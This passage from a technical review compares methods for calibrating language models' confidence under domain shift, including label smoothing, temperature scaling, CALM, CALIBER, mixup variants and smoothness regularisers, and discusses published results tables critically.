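Of these losses, only cross-entropy is proper. The others build in underconfidence to offset the overconfidence that comes from fitting a small sample, but the two errors are not guaranteed to be the same size. Their strength matters a great deal. At β = 0.1, the entropy penalty would still allow 99.995% confidence on the first review. Focal loss sets no upper limit on confidence, so it prevents overconfidence only if training ends before its weak gradients bring confidence close to 100%.

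Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with several losses on three tasks and tested each model on original and shifted data. Label smoothing and focal loss both gave better calibration overall than cross-entropy. Smoothed models had lower ECE on the shifted data than on the original data, while the opposite held for cross-entropy and focal loss. Xiao and colleagues recommend focal loss, partly because its confidence best separated shifted from original text. This advantage is doubtful under domain shift because a model may still be right about shifted text.

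Focal loss may also overcorrect, making a model underconfident. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier for harmful text trained with focal loss. On text from another domain, the classifier had an average F1 of 0.178 with a cut-off of 50%, compared with 0.603 with the best cut-off for each category. The paper concludes that the classifier is underconfident and links this to focal loss, although the domain shift could also have lowered the probabilities.

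### Smoothing and temperature have opposite strengths

Desai and Durrett tried both label smoothing, with α = 0.1, and temperature scaling on their three pairs of original and shifted datasets. They fitted each temperature on held-out data from the original domain. The table gives RoBERTa's ECE, along with the temperature that would have suited each dataset best:

| Test set | No remedy | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | Best temperature |
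|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (original) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 6.38 | 1.16 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 3.62 | 1.46 | 4.50 | 1.25 |
| QQP (original) | 2.33 | 0.88 | 6.11 | 1.39 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 9.55 | 7.86 | 8.91 | 2.79 |
| SWAG (original) | 1.76 | 0.76 | 8.81 | 1.10 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 11.93 | 11.22 | 2.14 | 2.77 |

Label smoothing cut ECE on HellaSWAG from 11.93 to 2.14 points but raised it on SWAG from 1.76 to 8.81. Temperature scaling cut the original ECE by more than half on SWAG but barely reduced it on HellaSWAG.

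Temperature scaling failed on HellaSWAG because the temperature fitted on SWAG was far too low. The last column shows that SWAG needs a temperature of 1.10 and HellaSWAG needs 2.77. SNLI and MNLI need similar temperatures, and the correction transferred well for that pair.

Xiao and colleagues found that temperature scaling reduced ECE more on shifted data than on original data, but there was more error to remove on the shifted data. RoBERTa's ECE fell by 2.2 points on MNLI (shifted) and 1.1 points on SNLI (original), and it was still higher on MNLI afterwards.

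### Does smoothing simply lower confidence everywhere?

A simple explanation for these results is that label smoothing lowers confidence by about the same amount on all data. It would then improve calibration only where the shift has reduced accuracy more than confidence, by about that amount.

Desai and Durrett's figures allow a rough test. Suppose that RoBERTa was slightly overconfident on SWAG before smoothing and underconfident afterwards, with the same accuracy. Its average confidence then fell by 1.76 + 8.81 = 10.6 points. If smoothing also took 10.6 points off on HellaSWAG, overconfidence of 11.9 points would shrink to 1.4, close to the measured ECE of 2.14. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

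| Shifted test set | RoBERTa: expected ECE | RoBERTa: measured | BERT: expected ECE | BERT: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 4.7 | 4.50 | 2.6 | 3.74 |
| HellaSWAG | 1.4 | 2.14 | 0.1 | 5.73 |
| TwitterPPDB | 1.1 | 8.91 | 0.5 | 6.30 |

The explanation correctly predicts that smoothing helps BERT and slightly harms RoBERTa on MNLI, but it fails for both models on the tweets. There, smoothing either barely lowered confidence or left some answers overconfident and others underconfident.

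The account is therefore a good first guess, but a developer cannot rely on it for a new domain. It also gives no reason to expect better answers, and smoothing doesn't seem to produce them. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports experiments in which smoothing did not improve language models' generalisation to shifted data.

### Smoothing during instruction-tuning

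Instruction-tuned models are often overconfident enough for label smoothing to help. Huang and colleagues compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU and found that tuning made them overconfident, regardless of the tuning data.

They suggest that tuning makes a model's internal features more redundant, and cite a theorem in which the upper bound on calibration error under shift grows as the features become more correlated. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't establish it, because the theorem only limits how large the error can be and assumes that pairs of features follow a normal distribution.

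The case for label smoothing is more direct. Huang and colleagues show that the extra term in the smoothed loss tracks the average gap between the largest logit and the others, to within a constant. Smoothing therefore penalises the growth in logits that cross-entropy encourages.

To test it, they tuned three pretrained models on three instruction datasets, with and without 10% smoothing. These are the ECE values on MMLU, without and then with smoothing:

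| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Accuracy on MMLU changed by at most 1.1 points. ECE also fell in every comparison on HellaSWAG and ARC-Easy. However, Mistral and Gemma have exactly the same HellaSWAG numbers after tuning on Alpaca, which looks like a copying error, so the MMLU results are safer evidence.

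These improvements are consistent with the RoBERTa results. The models were initially overconfident, and the test resembles a domain shift because general instructions differ from multiple-choice exam questions.

### Why smoothing fails in some models

In the Llama 3 family, label smoothing clearly improved calibration at 8 billion parameters but helped much less at 3 billion and 1 billion. Huang and colleagues trace this to the last layer, where each token's logit is the dot product of the model's final vector and that token's weights. If the sizes of the weights and of the vector's entries are limited, the final vectors in the smaller models, which have fewer entries, allow only smaller logits.

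This limit matters more when the vocabulary is large. If the top token's logit exceeds every other logit by 10, its probability is 99.99% among four options but only about 8% among 256,000 tokens, because so many small probabilities add up. Huang and colleagues prove that the lowest possible entropy rises with vocabulary size and falls steeply as the vector gets longer. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become very confident, in which case smoothing has no overconfidence to remove.

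It is less clear whether this happens in practice. The theorem covers probabilities over the whole vocabulary, but a multiple-choice test compares only a few options, and a model can strongly favour one of them even if it assigns much of its probability to other tokens.

Gemma 2 is also hard to reconcile with the theorem. The 2-billion-parameter version has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a fairly short final vector, yet it was the most overconfident model in the table and gained most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a cap on the size of its logits. But a cap can only shrink logits, which should make high confidence harder to reach. The practical advice to check that a model is overconfident before smoothing its labels does not depend on the theorem.

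Smoothing can also use a lot of memory with large vocabularies, because the loss involves every token's logit, not just the correct token's. For a batch of 8,192 tokens, a standard implementation needed 28,000 megabytes to compute the loss and its gradients. Huang and colleagues wrote a faster version that needed 1,164 megabytes.

### Smoothing across languages

In January 2026, Huang, Lu and colleagues extended the tests to translated versions of MMLU in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 with up to ten. The researchers smoothed labels only in the instruction data, most of which is in widely used languages.

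These are the average ECE values across languages after tuning on OpenHermes:

| Model | GlobalMMLU: pretrained | No smoothing | Smoothing | MMLU-ProX: pretrained | No smoothing | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| Mistral, 7B | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 14.3 | 15.9 | 15.3 |

On GlobalMMLU, label smoothing brought every model close to the calibration of its pretrained version. It helped much less on the harder MMLU-ProX questions, where Llama's ECE barely changed. Instruction-tuning did not always worsen average calibration. Without smoothing, Mistral's ECE on MMLU-ProX fell from 15.0 to 13.2 after tuning.

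Label smoothing also reduces overconfidence in languages that are absent from the tuning data. In Yoruba, for example, tuning raised confidence without raising accuracy, and smoothing undid much of the rise. This is probably because smoothing restrains the logits in a part of the network that all languages share.

The low ECE in these results may hide uninformative confidence. Gemma answered only 37% of the GlobalMMLU questions correctly, and its average entropy with smoothing was 1.67. The unit is apparently bits, in which case equal probabilities on all four options would give an entropy of 2. Such spread-out probabilities are appropriate for a model that is often guessing. But the study includes neither a Brier score nor AUROC, so we don't know whether the remaining differences in confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones.

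### When does a fitted temperature transfer?

A temperature fitted on clean text can work almost as well on text with light noise. In the French benchmark, Yu and colleagues fitted one temperature per model on unaltered questions and applied it to the heavily altered ones:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | NLL before | NLL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.61 | 2.43 | 0.681 | 0.675 |
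| Qwen3, 14B | 6.02 | 2.57 | 0.589 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3, 32B | 4.57 | 1.50 | 0.529 | 0.517 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 24.19 | 5.55 | 1.130 | 0.927 |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 16.76 | 6.07 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 16.63 | 3.10 | 0.897 | 0.605 |

The Brier score also improved for every model. The noise lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, and temperatures fitted separately on clean and altered text were similar. Correcting the spelling and then applying the temperature gave a better Brier score and NLL than either step alone. These results may not hold for heavier noise or for models fine-tuned for a task. Gasparin and Detommaso found simple corrections unreliable for such fine-tuned models when the text had spelling mistakes.

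Temperature scaling is much less reliable under strong domain shift. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four chat models on multiple-choice questions, using Alpaca's general instructions as the original domain. The correction reduced ECE for two models but raised it for the other two, in one case from 17.8 to 25.1 points. When they instead fitted the temperature on questions from the same collection as the test, ECE was between 2.2 and 5.9 points for all four.

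This experiment is a severe test because it changes the task format as well as the domain. Together with the RoBERTa results, it suggests that a temperature fitted on one dataset transfers to another when the best temperature for each is about the same. The drop in accuracy is only a rough guide to whether the temperature will transfer. RoBERTa's accuracy fell 12 points from SNLI to MNLI, where the temperature transferred, but only 4 points from QQP to the tweets, where it did not.

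In *Baszta*, temperature scaling appeared to help under strong shift, raising F1 on the out-of-domain Polish text from 0.603 to 0.699. Two other corrections fitted on the original domain had reached only about 0.22. But the higher score also depended on a cut-off for each category, and F1 measures how good the answers are rather than how well calibrated the confidence is.

If some labelled examples from the new domain are available, the simplest solution is to fit a new temperature on them. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) defends this as a very light form of fine-tuning that uses a small dataset to adjust one number instead of millions. This is less useful for a general assistant, because its developers may not know which domain the next question will come from.

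### Learning the correction during training

Jin and colleagues try to remove the need for a new temperature with CALM, a method they published in August 2026. It replaces the single temperature with a scale τ and a shift l for every token y, so that the adjusted logit is

z_y/τ_y + l_y.

Training then solves two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the model weights that minimise cross-entropy on the training labels, using the adjusted logits. The outer problem is to find the scales and shifts that maximise entropy on held-out inputs, which need no labels. In effect, CALM searches for the least confident model that still fits its training data. An exact solution would need second derivatives for billions of weights, so CALM instead takes a few ordinary training steps to estimate how far the weights are from the inner optimum, and penalises that distance.

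The table gives ECE, with accuracy in brackets. "Shifted" means the training data were Alpaca's instructions, and "matched" means they were multiple-choice questions like those in the test.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Vicuna | OLMo 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 (66.8%) | 5.8 (44.7%) | 11.2 (59.7%) | 33.5 (59.8%) |
| Shifted: temperature | 25.1 (66.8%) | 9.5 (44.7%) | 6.1 (59.7%) | 27.4 (59.8%) |
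| Shifted: entropy penalty | 14.3 (66.5%) | 4.8 (45.7%) | 13.9 (58.0%) | 21.0 (44.2%) |
| Shifted: CALM | 10.5 (64.5%) | 3.8 (45.0%) | 8.8 (59.0%) | 8.2 (51.6%) |
| Matched: temperature | 2.2 (66.8%) | 2.9 (44.7%) | 5.9 (59.7%) | 5.6 (59.8%) |
| Matched: label smoothing | 5.0 (65.9%) | 6.5 (42.7%) | 5.1 (62.1%) | 19.0 (53.5%) |
| Matched: entropy penalty | 21.3 (74.2%) | 24.7 (53.4%) | 23.6 (69.9%) | 27.3 (67.0%) |
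| Matched: CALM | 17.5 (68.1%) | 3.8 (45.7%) | 8.6 (62.2%) | 25.3 (60.9%) |

Under shift, CALM had the lowest ECE of these methods on three of the four models. Its largest gain, on Mistral, came with an 8-point drop in accuracy. Jin and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest ECE among those that kept accuracy above 80% of its starting value, which permits losses of this size. The results for Llama and Mistral varied considerably between repeated runs.

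With matched data, plain temperature scaling beat CALM on every model, by a wide margin on Llama and Mistral. CALM is therefore worth considering only when there are no labelled examples from the new domain.

The entropy penalty did badly with matched data, even though Jin and colleagues tuned its strength. Fine-tuning on 2,000 questions raised accuracy by 7 to 10 points but left ECE above 20. The penalty was evidently too weak to offset the overconfidence from a small training set. Temperature scaling could probably correct much of this error afterwards without reducing accuracy.

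In the same study, models fine-tuned on the matched data with label smoothing lost between 13.6 and 15.5 points of average accuracy on five other benchmarks, while CALM's models lost none. Huang and colleagues saw no such loss, but they tuned on general instructions. Smoothing on a small, narrow dataset may be riskier because it also changes the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task.

### Training the confidence that a model states

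Temperature scaling, softened labels and confidence penalties act on softmax probabilities. A model that reasons in writing before it answers has no single set of label probabilities to correct. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) notes that both written reasoning and reinforcement learning tend to worsen the calibration a model gains from pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts questions and is trained to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Rewarding only correct answers does not train the model to state its confidence accurately.

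Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, add rewards for the stated confidence. Their model writes down one percentage before it reasons and another after it answers. With p for the stated confidence and t for its target, each reward is

1 − (p − t)².

For confidence stated before reasoning, the target is the share of the model's attempts at that question that are correct. For confidence stated after answering, the target is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so in both cases the model maximises its expected reward by stating the true probability. Training keeps the reward for correct answers because the model could otherwise get the full calibration reward by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

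Finlay and colleagues trained two models on maths problems with numerical answers, then tested them on other maths problems and on three collections of factual and scientific questions. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model's confidence after answering, given as ECE / AUROC:

| Test set | Reward for correct answers only | With one confidence, after answering | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
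| BigMathDigits (original) | 21.1 / 0.50 | 9.2 / 0.75 | 2.8 / 0.81 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60.9 / 0.50 | 14.9 / 0.60 | 9.3 / 0.59 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 31.7 / 0.67 | 16.1 / 0.81 | 8.2 / 0.81 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 78.9 / 0.63 | 54.6 / 0.66 | 29.6 / 0.67 |

Most of the improvement in AUROC comes from rewarding confidence at all, as the method in the middle column already does. The second percentage mainly improves ECE. Accuracy on the maths problems was 0.9 points lower than in the first column. Finlay and colleagues selected the training checkpoint on the same maths problems they report, so the first row may slightly overstate performance, but this does not affect the other three rows.

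The choice of targets also affects calibration. Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, so that the confidence before reasoning had to predict a single answer and the confidence after reasoning had to predict the average success rate. The swap raised ECE on all three shifted test sets for both models, but made little difference to the smaller model on the original maths problems.

AUROC should be reported alongside ECE because a model can have a low ECE even when its confidence barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. One competing method trained the 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning. Its ECE on the maths problems was 2.3 points, almost equal to CALIBER's 2.2, but its AUROC was 0.51, barely better than chance, compared with 0.80 for CALIBER.

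Models trained to state their confidence still do not fully adjust it to unfamiliar questions. The 7-billion-parameter model answered only 5% of the SimpleQA questions correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence on them still averaged about 35% after CALIBER training.

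## Does training on mixed or synthetic examples help?

Label smoothing softens the labels of real training examples. Other methods create extra examples, either by blending pairs of real ones or by rewriting the text. These methods often improve calibration on data like the training set, especially when that set is small. Under domain shift their results are mixed, and for some methods they have varied widely between experiments.

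### How mixup blends two examples

Mixup, which *mixup* (2017) introduced, trains a network on weighted averages of two inputs and of their labels:

x_mix = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

y_mix = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each y is a list with 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Mixup draws λ, which lies between 0 and 1, from a Beta(α, α) distribution. As α approaches zero, nearly every λ is close to 0 or 1, and mixup approaches ordinary training.

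Mixup for text blends the vectors that represent words, because words themselves can't be averaged. It uses either the embeddings, which enter the network's first layer, or the hidden states that come out of its last layer.

Suppose a positive review has the vector (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), a negative one has (1.5, 1.0, 0.0), and λ is 0.8. The blend is (0.7, −0.6, 1.6), and its target is 80% positive and 20% negative. The loss on it is 0.50 if the model predicts 80% positive but 0.93 if it predicts 99%, so the model can no longer keep lowering its loss by inflating the logits.

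Blending softens labels unevenly. A blend of two positive reviews is still labelled 100% positive. With α at 0.4, about half of all blends take at least 90% of their content from one example.

*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) collects findings, mostly from image classifiers, that mixup acts as a form of label smoothing and reduces overconfidence. It also cites theoretical work in which mixup improves calibration most when a model has more parameters than training examples. Fine-tuned language models meet that condition, but the theory concerns much simpler statistical models.

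### Small moves and adversarial moves

A straight line between two examples may pass through regions that contain no real text. In 2020, Kong and colleagues proposed staying much closer to the real examples. They add two terms to the cross-entropy loss, each with a weight of 1.

The **interpolation term** moves an embedding x slightly towards a randomly chosen partner x̃ and blends the labels:

x′ = the point within δ_on of x that minimises D(f(x′), f(x̃))

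y′ = (1 − δ_y)y + δ_y ỹ

R_on = the average of KL(y′, p(x′))

Here f(x) is the feature vector that BERT computes from x, and D is a distance based on the angle between two such vectors. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predicted probabilities p(x′) are from the target y′. No entry of the embedding may change by more than δ_on = 0.0001. The value of δ_y is 0.1.

The **uncertainty term** makes a larger move in the direction that most increases the loss, then rewards the model for spreading its probability over the labels:

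x″ = the point at distance δ_off from x that maximises the cross-entropy loss for label y

R_off = −(the average entropy of p(x″))

δ_off is 0.001, so this move is ten times as large as the other. The altered embedding represents text unlike anything in the training set.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of examples and give each one a random partner from the same batch.
2. Start x′ at a random point near x, take one step that brings its features closer to the partner's, and trim any change that exceeds δ_on.
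3. Blend the two labels.
4. Start x″ at another random point near x, take one step that increases the loss, and place the result at distance δ_off.
5. Add up the cross-entropy and the two extra terms, and update the weights.

An exact search for x′ and x″ would take many steps, but Kong and colleagues found that one was enough.

### What the two terms did for BERT

Kong and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to sort newsgroup posts, scientific articles and questions from Yahoo by topic. They used each collection twice, once with all its classes and once with some left out. The training sets had between 7,000 and 23,000 examples. The table gives ECE, averaged over five random starts:

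| Method | Newsgroups, 15 classes | Newsgroups, 20 | Articles, 100 | Articles, 134 | Yahoo, 8 | Yahoo, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.24 | 11.61 | 6.81 | 6.74 | 10.11 | 10.54 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.42 | 8.17 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.18 | 4.24 |
| Label smoothing | 4.35 | 6.15 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.89 | 3.61 |
| Entropy penalty | 7.16 | 6.10 | 3.74 | 3.35 | 3.42 | 2.96 |
| Mixup, embeddings | 5.98 | 9.02 | 4.72 | 4.21 | 4.60 | 5.18 |
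| Mixup, hidden states | 5.04 | 7.78 | 6.48 | 6.68 | 7.01 | 6.07 |
| Both new terms | 3.69 | 4.43 | 3.24 | 3.04 | 3.03 | 3.42 |

The new method had the lowest ECE in five of the six settings and changed accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Its lead over the best alternative was usually well under a point, and five runs are few for judging margins that small. However, Kong and colleagues tuned the competing regularisers separately for each dataset and used one setting of their own method throughout.

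The interpolation term closely resembles label smoothing. If x′ barely differs from x, the average target over many random partners is 90% for the example's own label, with the other 10% spread over all labels in proportion to their frequency. Without the uncertainty term, the smallest move tested, 0.00001, gave an ECE of 4.69 with 15 newsgroup classes and 6.35 with 20, close to the results of label smoothing. Larger moves reduced ECE to as little as 2.77 and 4.43, so moving towards another example does seem to improve calibration beyond what label smoothing achieves.

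The uncertainty term matters most for inputs from unseen classes. When the classifier for all 20 newsgroup topics was also given film reviews, the detection score, NBAUCC, rose from 21.65 with ordinary fine-tuning to 63.92 with both terms. It was 47.00 with the entropy penalty and 43.87 with the interpolation term alone. Posts on newsgroup topics left out of training were much harder to detect. For these, the score rose from 2.66 with ordinary fine-tuning to only 9.69 with both terms, compared with 8.78 with the entropy penalty.

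This protection makes the model less accurate and less well calibrated on familiar text. With 15 newsgroup classes, the interpolation term alone, at its best setting, gave an ECE of 2.77 and an accuracy of 88.7%, compared with 3.69 and 87.4% for both terms together. A developer who doesn't expect inputs from unseen classes may therefore do better without the uncertainty term. If the adversarial move is too small, the altered examples resemble real ones and the model becomes underconfident.

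### The same method under domain shift

Kong and colleagues drew all their shifted inputs from unseen classes, so their experiments don't show whether the uncertainty term makes a model underconfident under domain shift.

Park and Caragea (2022), in *A Data Cartography based MixUp for Pre-trained Language Models*, tested the method on the three dataset pairs that Desai and Durrett used:

| Test set | Accuracy (%): ordinary BERT | Accuracy (%): Kong and colleagues' method | ECE: ordinary BERT | ECE: Kong and colleagues' method |
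|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (original) | 90.0 | 89.3 | 2.54 | 2.16 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 73.5 | 64.9 | 7.09 | 17.75 |
| QQP (original) | 90.3 | 90.2 | 2.71 | 5.22 |
| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 87.6 | 74.5 | 8.51 | 11.83 |
| SWAG (original) | 79.4 | 79.4 | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 34.5 | 32.5 | 12.62 | 31.61 |

The method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every shifted set, but probably not because of underconfidence. HellaSWAG has four options, so confidence can't fall below 25%, and accuracy was only 32.5%. The ECE of 31.61 is therefore almost certainly due mainly to overconfidence.

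These results come from the developers of a competing method, who describe Kong and colleagues' technique only as blending guided by distances between features, so the version they tested may have lacked the uncertainty term. Accuracy also fell by 13 points on tweets but barely changed on the Quora questions, which is strange. The test is a good reason not to assume that success with unseen classes carries over to domain shift, but it doesn't establish how the full method behaves.

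### Choosing which examples to blend

Ordinary mixup pairs examples at random. In *On the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models using Mixup*, Park and Caragea (2022) instead blend easy examples with hard ones. They measure difficulty by the margin, which is the logit of the correct label minus the largest other logit, averaged over the training epochs. They count the half of the examples with the larger margins as easy.

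Every example then gets two partners from the opposite half, the most similar and the least similar by "saliency". Here, saliency means the size of the loss's slope with respect to each logit, rather than the usual meaning of how much each input word affects the answer. It equals 1 − p for the correct label and p for every other label, where p is that label's probability. Two examples are similar if their saliency values have the same proportions across the labels. The real example has a weight of 0.8 in the loss, and its blends with the two partners have 0.1 each.

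The table shows ECE for BERT before → after temperature scaling:

| Test set | Ordinary fine-tuning | Mixup, embeddings | Mixup, hidden states | Guided mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (original) | 2.54 → 1.14 | 7.73 → 3.18 | 3.17 → 1.77 | 1.29 → 0.77 |
| MNLI (shifted) | 7.09 → 3.61 | 19.51 → 3.56 | 12.92 → 2.34 | 2.73 → 3.50 |
| QQP (original) | 2.71 → 0.97 | 9.04 → 3.36 | 8.55 → 6.11 | 2.05 → 1.02 |
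| TwitterPPDB (shifted) | 8.51 → 7.15 | 11.70 → 5.03 | 12.10 → 7.98 | 5.69 → 3.16 |
| SWAG (original) | 2.49 → 0.85 | 7.08 → 2.08 | 5.18 → 1.09 | 2.01 → 0.81 |
| HellaSWAG (shifted) | 12.62 → 12.83 | 10.93 → 4.24 | 9.82 → 5.12 | 5.49 → 4.11 |

Without temperature scaling, guided mixup gave the best calibration on all six test sets and changed accuracy by less than half a point. For RoBERTa, it reduced ECE from 3.62 to 1.41 on MNLI, from 9.55 to 3.94 on tweets and from 11.93 to 2.40 on HellaSWAG.

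Guided mixup's calibration advantage is smaller after temperature scaling. Ordinary mixup then matches it on MNLI and HellaSWAG, though not on tweets. Guided mixup is still more accurate, because ordinary mixup on embeddings lost more than 4 points of accuracy on both SWAG and MNLI.

Saliency probably does not explain the improvement. With two labels, both numbers in the list equal 1 − p, so all examples have the same proportions and none is more similar than another. Yet on the two-label tweet task, leaving out the "dissimilar" partner raised BERT's ECE from 5.37 to 8.33 in a version that also used label smoothing. Some of the apparent benefit must come from something else, such as the number of blends or chance differences between runs.

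Park and Caragea's data cartography paper helps separate the effect of blending from the effect of data selection. They selected the third of the examples that BERT learned most easily and the third whose predictions fluctuated most during training, removed easy examples that were probably mislabelled, and blended across the two groups. ECE fell from 7.09 to 2.91 on MNLI and from 12.62 to 9.45 on HellaSWAG. But ordinary training on the two selected thirds, without blending, gave 3.46 and 9.68, so most of the improvement on these two datasets came from leaving out part of the training data. Blending made more difference on tweets, where ECE was 6.08 with it and 8.04 without it.

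### Why do results for ordinary mixup disagree?

Both kinds of mixup reduced ECE on all six datasets in Kong and colleagues' experiments, but raised BERT's ECE on all three original test sets in Park and Caragea's guided mixup paper. One difference is that Kong and colleagues' models started out much more overconfident, so softer labels had more to correct.

Overcorrection doesn't explain everything, though. If mixup on embeddings had made BERT underconfident on SWAG, the temperature fitted there would have raised its confidence. That should have worsened ECE on HellaSWAG, where the model was only 33% accurate, but ECE fell from 10.93 to 4.24.

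The details of the training set-up seem to matter as well. Park and Caragea report an ECE of 8.55 for mixup on hidden states in one paper and 3.02 in the other, using the same model on QQP. A developer can't rely on published results for mixup without testing it on their own task.

### Synthetic sentences

Rewriting the training text avoids blending vectors and usually keeps the original label. Park and Caragea paraphrased training sentences by translating them into German and back. This lowered BERT's ECE on SWAG from 2.49 to 1.24, but raised it on HellaSWAG from 12.62 to 22.68 and slightly on the other two shifted sets.

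Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Are Data Augmentation Methods in Named Entity Recognition Applicable for Uncertainty Estimation?*, found a similar pattern for a model that finds names in text and labels each by type, such as person or place. Their most effective method hides the names in a sentence and has a language model fill in new ones of the same type. On phone conversations, this method lowered ECE from 31.17 to 25.71, slightly below the 26.46 achieved with label smoothing.

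The benefit carried over to some genres but not to distant ones. The model trained on phone conversations improved on broadcast news, from 35.47 to 29.46, but got worse on web text, from 46.38 to 50.52. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute the worse result to the new sentences, which lie close to the old ones in the model's vector space and do not cover the regions that web text occupies.

### Mixup in decoder-only models

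Later work has applied mixup to decoder-only models, but mostly to improve accuracy. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, blend easy examples with hard ones of the same class to reduce the model's reliance on misleading shortcuts. Across five test sets that differ from the training data, average accuracy rose from 58.5% to 63.9% for GPT-2 Medium and from 64.3% to 70.0% for GPT-2 Large. Because both examples have the same label, the training target still gives that label 100% probability, so the method does not directly limit confidence.

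Korakakis and colleagues also tested ordinary mixup with BERT. Mixup raised accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs of HANS from 62.4% to 69.3%, but barely changed the average on GLUE-X, from 69.3% to 69.4%. On Amazon reviews from new reviewers, the 10th-percentile accuracy fell from 53.8% to 52.4%. Ordinary mixup may therefore help against a particular shortcut but not under domain shift in general.

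For models that write whole responses, *SFTMix* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs a response that a reference model predicted well with one it predicted poorly, then averages their last hidden states and next-token labels at each position. When Llama 3.1 was tuned on Alpaca, adding a loss on these mixed examples with a weight of 0.2 raised GPT-4's average rating of its answers from 4.36 to 4.58 out of 10.

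The clearest calibration results for a decoder-only model come from Xie and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 3 with LoRA. Ordinary mixup reduced ECE on ARC-Challenge from 17.24 to 10.53 but lowered accuracy from 81.3% to 79.6%. It reduced ECE by less than 0.6 points on ARC-Easy and SciQ, where ordinary fine-tuning had an ECE of about 6.5. MIT-A, a variant designed to avoid the harm that mixup's softened labels can do to calibration, reduced ECE further on ARC-Challenge without lowering accuracy. Ordinary mixup did little for Llama 3 under domain shift, as a later comparison of the regularisers shows.

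## Does making the model less sensitive to small input changes help?

Mixup trains a model on points between real examples. Smoothness regularisers instead change a real example slightly and penalise the model if its output, or the output of one of its layers, changes much. Tokens are discrete, so these methods change their embeddings. Researchers hope that a model that barely responds to such changes will also handle typos and unfamiliar wording better, and will be less prone to extreme confidence.

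These methods usually raise accuracy by a few points at most, on both clean and changed text. They have lowered ECE in several experiments, mostly by small amounts, but some of the penalties can reward higher confidence.

### Lipschitz continuity, the Jacobian and the Hessian

A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The smallest such L, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that the output can move per unit of movement in the input. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, as Jukić and Šnajder point out, so in practice researchers work with slopes at individual inputs.

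The Jacobian J holds these slopes. Its entry in row i and column j is the slope of output i with respect to input j, and a small change ε in the input moves the output by about Jε. For example, if a function with two inputs and two outputs has a Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), a change of length 0.1 that raises both inputs equally moves the output by 0.3. A change of length 0.1 that raises one input and lowers the other by the same amount moves the output by only 0.1.

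The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, which is 3 here. The Lipschitz constant of a smooth function is the largest spectral norm of its Jacobian over all inputs. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) ≈ 3.16. It is easier to estimate and never smaller than the spectral norm, so pushing it below 3 would also push the spectral norm below 3. A smaller reduction might not lower the spectral norm. For example, a matrix with the rows (3.1, 0) and (0, 0) has a lower Frobenius norm than the original but a higher spectral norm.

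Each output has its own Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures curvature, or how quickly the slopes change as the input moves. A small Jacobian at a training example means only that the function is flat at that point, while a small Hessian means the slopes stay similar nearby.

### Five ways to test a small change

The best-known smoothness methods don't compute a Jacobian. They change the embeddings, run the model again and compare the results.

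| Method | How it chooses the change | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual adversarial training | Searches for the change that alters the probabilities most | Difference between the two sets of probabilities |
| SMART | Searches in the same way | The same, measured in both directions |
| R3F | Draws random noise | The same as SMART |
| FreeLB | Searches for the change that raises the loss most | Cross-entropy on the changed input |
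| LNSR | Draws random noise | Movement in the output of every layer |

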